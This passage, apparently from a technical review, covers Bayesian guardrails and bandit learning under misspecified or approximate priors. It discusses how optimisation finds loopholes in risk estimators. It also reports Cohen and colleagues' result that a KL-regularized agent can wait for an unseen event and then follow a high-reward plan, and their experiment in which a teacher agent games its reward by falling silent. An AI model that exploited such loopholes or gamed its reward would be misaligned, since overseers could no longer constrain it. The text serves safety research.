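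The learner therefore has to keep both hypotheses while the record still works. Bengio and colleagues show that, as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability that both stay in the plausible set until the first failure approaches 1. If tampering counts as harm under "occurred", the guardrail can reject the first action that would tamper with the record. An averaging guardrail may permit that action. For example, if "occurred" has a weight of 0.05 and gives tampering a harm probability of 1, the average is 0.05, and the guardrail permits the action when $C$ is 0.1.

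As with Golden Handcuffs, the protection may end with the first occurrence. If a sensor breaks by accident and produces enough blank entries, "occurred" drops out of the plausible set, and the guardrail may then permit deliberate tampering.

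## When the prior or the posterior is wrong

The harm bounds for the plausible-set guardrail hold only if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. Suppose an arm is harmless for its first 100 pulls and harmful on every pull after that. The learner assumes that each arm has a fixed harm rate and starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), so none of its hypotheses describes this arm. After 100 harmless pulls, its posterior is Beta(1,101), and its estimated probability of harm on the next pull is 1/102, although the true probability is 1.

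Looking for the worst plausible hypothesis doesn't help. Suppose the learner instead gives equal weight to the 101 whole-number harm rates from 0 to 100 percent and uses a cut-off $\alpha$ of 0.0004. If one of these rates were true, the theorem would give just under 96 percent confidence. After 100 harmless pulls, the highest rate in the plausible set is 7 percent, so a guardrail with $C$ at 0.1 permits a pull that is certain to do harm.

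The learner is also slow to correct the mistake, because it averages each harmful pull with the 100 harmless ones. With the uniform prior and $C = 0.1$, an averaging guardrail permits 11 harmful pulls before its estimate passes the threshold.

The obvious fix is to add the missing hypotheses. Suppose the learner splits a total prior weight of 1 percent evenly among a thousand new hypotheses, in which the arm turns harmful at pull 1, pull 2 and so on up to pull 1,000. The true hypothesis then has a prior weight of 0.001 percent. After 100 harmless pulls, the average estimate is 0.56 percent. This is lower than before because the hypotheses in which the arm has not yet turned harmful predicted those pulls better than most fixed rates did. The averaging guardrail therefore still permits the first harmful pull, but that pull raises the estimate to 11 percent, and the guardrail blocks the arm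 after one harm instead of 11.

The plausible-set guardrail becomes too strict. For 95 percent confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0000005, and the set then includes the hypothesis that the first pull does harm. So the guardrail rejects the arm before anyone has tried it, and would reject every other arm with the same prior.

### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is false

A prior is misspecified when no hypothesis with positive weight is true. If the true hypothesis has positive weight but the weights are wrong, the error usually matters less as data accumulate. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data generally can't fix misspecification.

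Berk's theorem of 1966, which *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) restates, covers the case in which the learner's choices don't affect the data. The posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

where $p(z)$ is the true probability of observation $z$ and $q(z)$ is its probability under the hypothesis. For yes-or-no observations this is the divergence $d$ used earlier. On average, each observation shifts the log odds towards the closer of two hypotheses by the difference between their divergences.

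The hypothesis closest to the truth overall can still be very wrong about harm. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a drug and records headaches and severe reactions, which occur independently.

| | Headaches | Severe reactions | Divergence from the truth per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 50% | 0.1% | 0.041 |
| Hypothesis B | 30% | 2% | 0.087 |

Among a thousand patients, about 500 have headaches and 20 have severe reactions. Hypothesis A predicts only one severe reaction, but hypothesis B fits the headaches so badly that a learner that started with even odds ends up favouring A by about $10^{20}$ to 1. The learner is practically certain of a harm rate twenty times too low, even though it has seen all 20 severe reactions.

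The posterior can also be too narrow. Suppose patients come in families of ten who all react in the same way, and the learner treats them as independent. A thousand patients then provide only a hundred independent results, and with a true harm rate of 10 percent, the learner's 95 percent interval contains that rate less than half of the time. Jewson describes a common remedy, which raises the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1:

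$$p_w(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{w}.$$

Setting $w$ to 0.1 makes the learner count each family once, which gives the interval about the right width but does not change which hypothesis is closest. In the headache example, it reduces the odds in favour of A from $10^{20}:1$ to about $100:1$.

Other methods in Jewson's review replace the log-likelihood with a different measure of fit. A learner that scored the two hypotheses only on severe reactions would settle on B. But the designer would have to know in advance which observations matter for harm, and the learner would have to observe them.

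### A posterior that never settles

The posterior may not settle on anything. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin. The learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability $p$ and that it does so with probability $1-p$, and gives each a prior weight of one half. The log odds between them are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\times(\text{heads}-\text{tails}),$$

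which is a random walk with no tendency in either direction. With $p$ at 0.9, a lead of ten heads or ten tails, which is ordinary after a hundred tosses, gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1. The learner is therefore nearly certain most of the time, but it switches from one false hypothesis to the other infinitely often. If an untried arm were safe under one hypothesis and deadly under the other, a guardrail would keep changing its decision. The theorem that the true hypothesis keeps at least a fraction $\delta$ of its prior weight is no help, because that weight is zero.

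Positive weight on every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, is a weaker condition than positive weight on the exact truth. A continuous prior can satisfy only the weaker condition, which isn't always enough. David Freedman showed in 1963 that if an observation can take infinitely many values, the posterior can still converge to a wrong distribution. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found further failures in the more ordinary problem of estimating the centre of a distribution. These failures require hypotheses with infinitely many adjustable parameters. As Bengio and colleagues note, the posterior over a smooth family with finitely many parameters converges to the truth when the family contains it, so the usual Beta priors avoid this problem.

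### When the learner's choices produce the data

Berk's theorem doesn't cover bandits, where the posterior affects which arm the learner pulls and so which data it gets. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what Thompson sampling does with two arms and two hypotheses when neither hypothesis is true. In their model, each arm's rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

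Suppose two arms have true means of 1 and 0.5. The first hypothesis puts the means at 1 and 0, and the second puts them at 0 and 0.5. Each hypothesis is correct about the arm that looks best under it, so pulling that arm produces evidence for the hypothesis. Early luck determines which hypothesis the learner comes to believe. If it is the second, the learner settles on the second arm and earns 0.5 less per round, on average, than it would from the first arm, forever. Dai and colleagues call this regime self-confirming.

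In the self-defeating regime, each hypothesis loses support when the learner acts on it.

| | Mean of arm 1 | Mean of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 1 | 0 |
| Second hypothesis | 0 | 1 |
| Truth | −1 | 0.3 |

Arm 1 is harmful, and its results fit the second hypothesis better. But arm 2 gives much less reward than the second hypothesis predicts, so its results make the first hypothesis more plausible. Under the first hypothesis, arm 1 is the best arm. Each pull of arm 1 shifts the log odds towards the second hypothesis by 1.5 on average, and each pull of arm 2 shifts them back by 0.2. These shifts balance when arm 1 gets 2 of every 17 pulls, so the learner pulls the harmful arm in about 12 percent of rounds forever.

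If one of two hypotheses fits both arms better, the posterior converges to it, and regret is sublinear if that hypothesis recommends the better arm. Dai and colleagues expect that as the number of hypotheses grows, the posterior will more often settle on one or a few of them and less often keep switching among all of them forever.

### A prior that is slightly wrong

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure what a wrong prior costs when problems really are random draws from some other prior. They compare Thompson sampling under the two priors over $H$ rounds. If the arms' means never differ by more than $B$, the difference in expected total reward is at most

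$$2H^2\varepsilon B,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.

The proof starts from a single round, in which the two learners' probabilities of choosing each arm differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. Over $H$ rounds, their sequences of choices and results therefore differ with probability at most $2H\varepsilon$. When the sequences differ, the loss is at most $BH$, which gives a bound of $2BH^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and $B$ at 1, the bound is 0.2 over ten rounds and 20 over a hundred. Over a thousand rounds it is 2,000, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1,000. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for the worst pairs of priors the bound is tight up to a constant factor, provided that the number of arms is much larger than $H$ and $\varepsilon$ is small.

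The bound concerns reward, but the middle step of the proof also limits harm. If two sequences differ with probability at most $2H\varepsilon$, the wrong prior can't raise the probability of harm by more than that, which is 2 percentage points over ten rounds in the example. This would not hold for a guardrail, because the proof requires that a small change in the posterior cause only a small change in the learner's choices. A guardrail with $C$ at 0.05 forbids an arm at an estimate of 0.051 and permits it at 0.049.

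A learner that faces many similar problems can estimate the prior from the earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on problems with ten rounds and six arms, split into two groups of three with strong correlations within each group. A learner that used its first 5,000 problems to estimate the arms' average payoffs and correlations then did about as well as one that knew the prior. A learner that estimated only the averages levelled off well below that. If the payoffs include serious harm, the learner may cause a lot of it during those first 5,000 problems.

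Over long horizons, a prior that puts some weight on the truth is often good enough. However, *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) cites results in which the loss per round never vanishes under a prior that gives the best arm too little chance of being best. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) still assumes a correct prior. If the hypotheses themselves are wrong, the error can add regret every round. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) derives a regret bound for learners whose best available reward model is off by up to $\zeta$, and the bound includes a term of order $T\zeta^2$ from this error.

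### An approximate posterior

Even with a correct prior, the exact posterior is often too hard to compute. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, show that a small approximation error in every round can cause linear regret. In their example, two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5, but the prior means are 0.1 and 0.9. They ran Thompson sampling a thousand times for 100 rounds each, with the exact posterior and with two approximations that had the correct centre but 4.5 and 0.3 times the correct standard deviation. With the wider approximation, the algorithm explored too much. With the narrower one, it mostly pulled the worse arm and collected too little evidence to correct the mistake. Both approximations led to more regret than exact sampling.

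The second kind of error is especially dangerous for a learner that relies on penalties. Many approximation methods minimize $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, where $\Pi$ is the exact posterior and $Q$ is the approximation. If $Q$ leaves out a hypothesis of posterior probability $z$ and is otherwise proportional to $\Pi$, this divergence is only

$$-\log(1-z).$$

If a disaster hypothesis has a probability of 0.01, dropping it can produce an error of only about 0.01. An error that small can still keep a Golden Handcuffs agent from calling its mentor.

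Phan and colleagues restore sublinear regret under errors of this kind by having the learner sometimes pull an arm at random. The probability of doing so must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that random pulls never stop. A probability of $1/t$ in round $t$ is enough, which means about 14 random pulls in a million rounds. If one of the arms is deadly, this fix has the same flaw as asymptotic optimality, because the learner will eventually pull every arm.

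Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, avoid forced exploration by using a stronger condition, which bounds the inference error in two different divergences at once. They prove that regret then grows at the same rate as with exact inference, with larger constants. A bound on only one divergence isn't enough. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) notes that approximate samplers generally have no regret guarantees. The results above also concern total reward, so they don't show how often an approximate guardrail would permit a harmful arm.

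### Optimisation finds the errors

A guardrail with a low average error rate can still fail often when an agent searches for the best permitted action. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful arms, all with higher rewards than any safe arm, and the guardrail wrongly permits each one with probability 1 percent, independently of the others. If the agent proposes one of these arms at random, the guardrail permits it 1 percent of the time. If the agent instead looks for the permitted arm with the highest reward, it chooses a harmful one more than 99.99 percent of the time. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this among their open problems, in which the agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

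Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study the same effect in a method that developers use to train language models. A base model first learns to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to earn reward, with a penalty or limit on the divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ of the new policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\beta$. If the base policy takes an action with probability $p$, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of $\log(1/p)$. If $p$ is 1 in 22,000, the divergence is about 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite.

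The protection would be strong if the base policy were the trusted policy itself, but it is only an imitation. Suppose trusted people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitation takes it with probability 0.005 because it was learned from too little data to rule the action out. The imitation is still very good, since the divergence of the trusted policy from it is only 0.005. A third policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the trusted policy, because it sometimes takes an action that trusted people never take.

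Cohen and colleagues prove a more troubling result for a Bayesian imitator with the universal prior from the Golden Handcuffs design. Every hypothesis about the trusted people has a copy in which they act the same until some event $E$ that has never happened, then switch to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. As with the spliced hypotheses in that design, no data can have favoured either version. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the description, the copies together have at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight. A policy that waits for $E$ and then follows the plan therefore diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats.

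That limit applies to the agent's whole future. If $\Delta$ is 25 bits, a total budget of 18 nats lets the agent follow the plan forever, even if no trusted person would follow it for a moment. Such copies make the imitator permissive, whereas in Golden Handcuffs they make the learner cautious. More training data barely helps, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

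### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers capped the policy's total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

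With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and the agent's silence leaves room for many such replies. The agent used much of its budget early, on falling silent, which was unlikely under the base model. Staying silent then used very little, because the base model predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, but less successfully. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of cases and over the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent.

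Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitative model but moved further than that from the people the model imitates. With the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20, so a low average divergence per token is weak evidence of safety.

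The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. The theorem also relies on the plans that earn the most reward being generally simple, which the experiment doesn't test. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure, and a silent teacher is a harmless example of it.

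### An imitator that leaves some probability unused

Their proposed alternative uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed in 2022. It forms the same plausible set as the guardrail and gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any hypothesis in the set:

$$\nu_\alpha(a)=\min_{i\,\in\,\text{plausible set}} q_i(a),$$

where $q_i(a)$ is the probability that the trusted person takes action $a$ under hypothesis $i$. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks for help.

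If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the trusted person would. The penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the penalty for departing from the trusted policy, and it is infinite for an action that the person never takes. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

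This corrects the imitator's excessive openness but not misspecification. The true description of the trusted person still needs a prior weight above $\alpha/\delta$, and if no hypothesis describes that person correctly, the minimum can be too high. The agent must also be able to decline to act, since every action may have probability zero. The sum over time of the cube of the imitator's probability of asking is finite, so that probability falls to zero. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step, but without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses, they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible.

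### Reasoning about an arm without pulling it

Some critics object that bandits are too simple a model of a capable agent. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom can learn whether it is poisonous without eating it, by comparing it with pictures of poisonous species, asking an expert or sending a piece to a laboratory. On this view, the dilemma between exploring and staying safe comes from assuming that an agent can learn about an arm only by pulling it.

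The objection is fair against results for independent arms, such as the calculation that proving an arm safe takes thousands of harmless pulls, but it has less force against the newer results. In the general theorem of Bengio and colleagues, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over entire sequences of observations, and the probability of harm can depend on everything observed so far. Cohen and colleagues likewise treat the agent's interaction with its environment as one long history, without repeated episodes. A hypothesis can therefore include chemistry, the contents of a book or the reliability of an expert, and relate them to an untried arm.

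Reasoning of this kind reduces the need for dangerous experiments, but it makes the agent more dependent on its prior. Suppose a learner has seen thousands of harmless uses of one drug and is considering a new drug with the same active ingredient. It is 90 percent sure that only this ingredient determines whether the drug is harmful. If something else in the new drug matters, the drug will harm half of all patients. The learner therefore estimates the risk of harm at about 5 percent, and further use of the old drug can't reduce that estimate. If the learner should have been only 60 percent sure, the estimate should have been about 20 percent, but the old drug's record would be the same and couldn't reveal the error.
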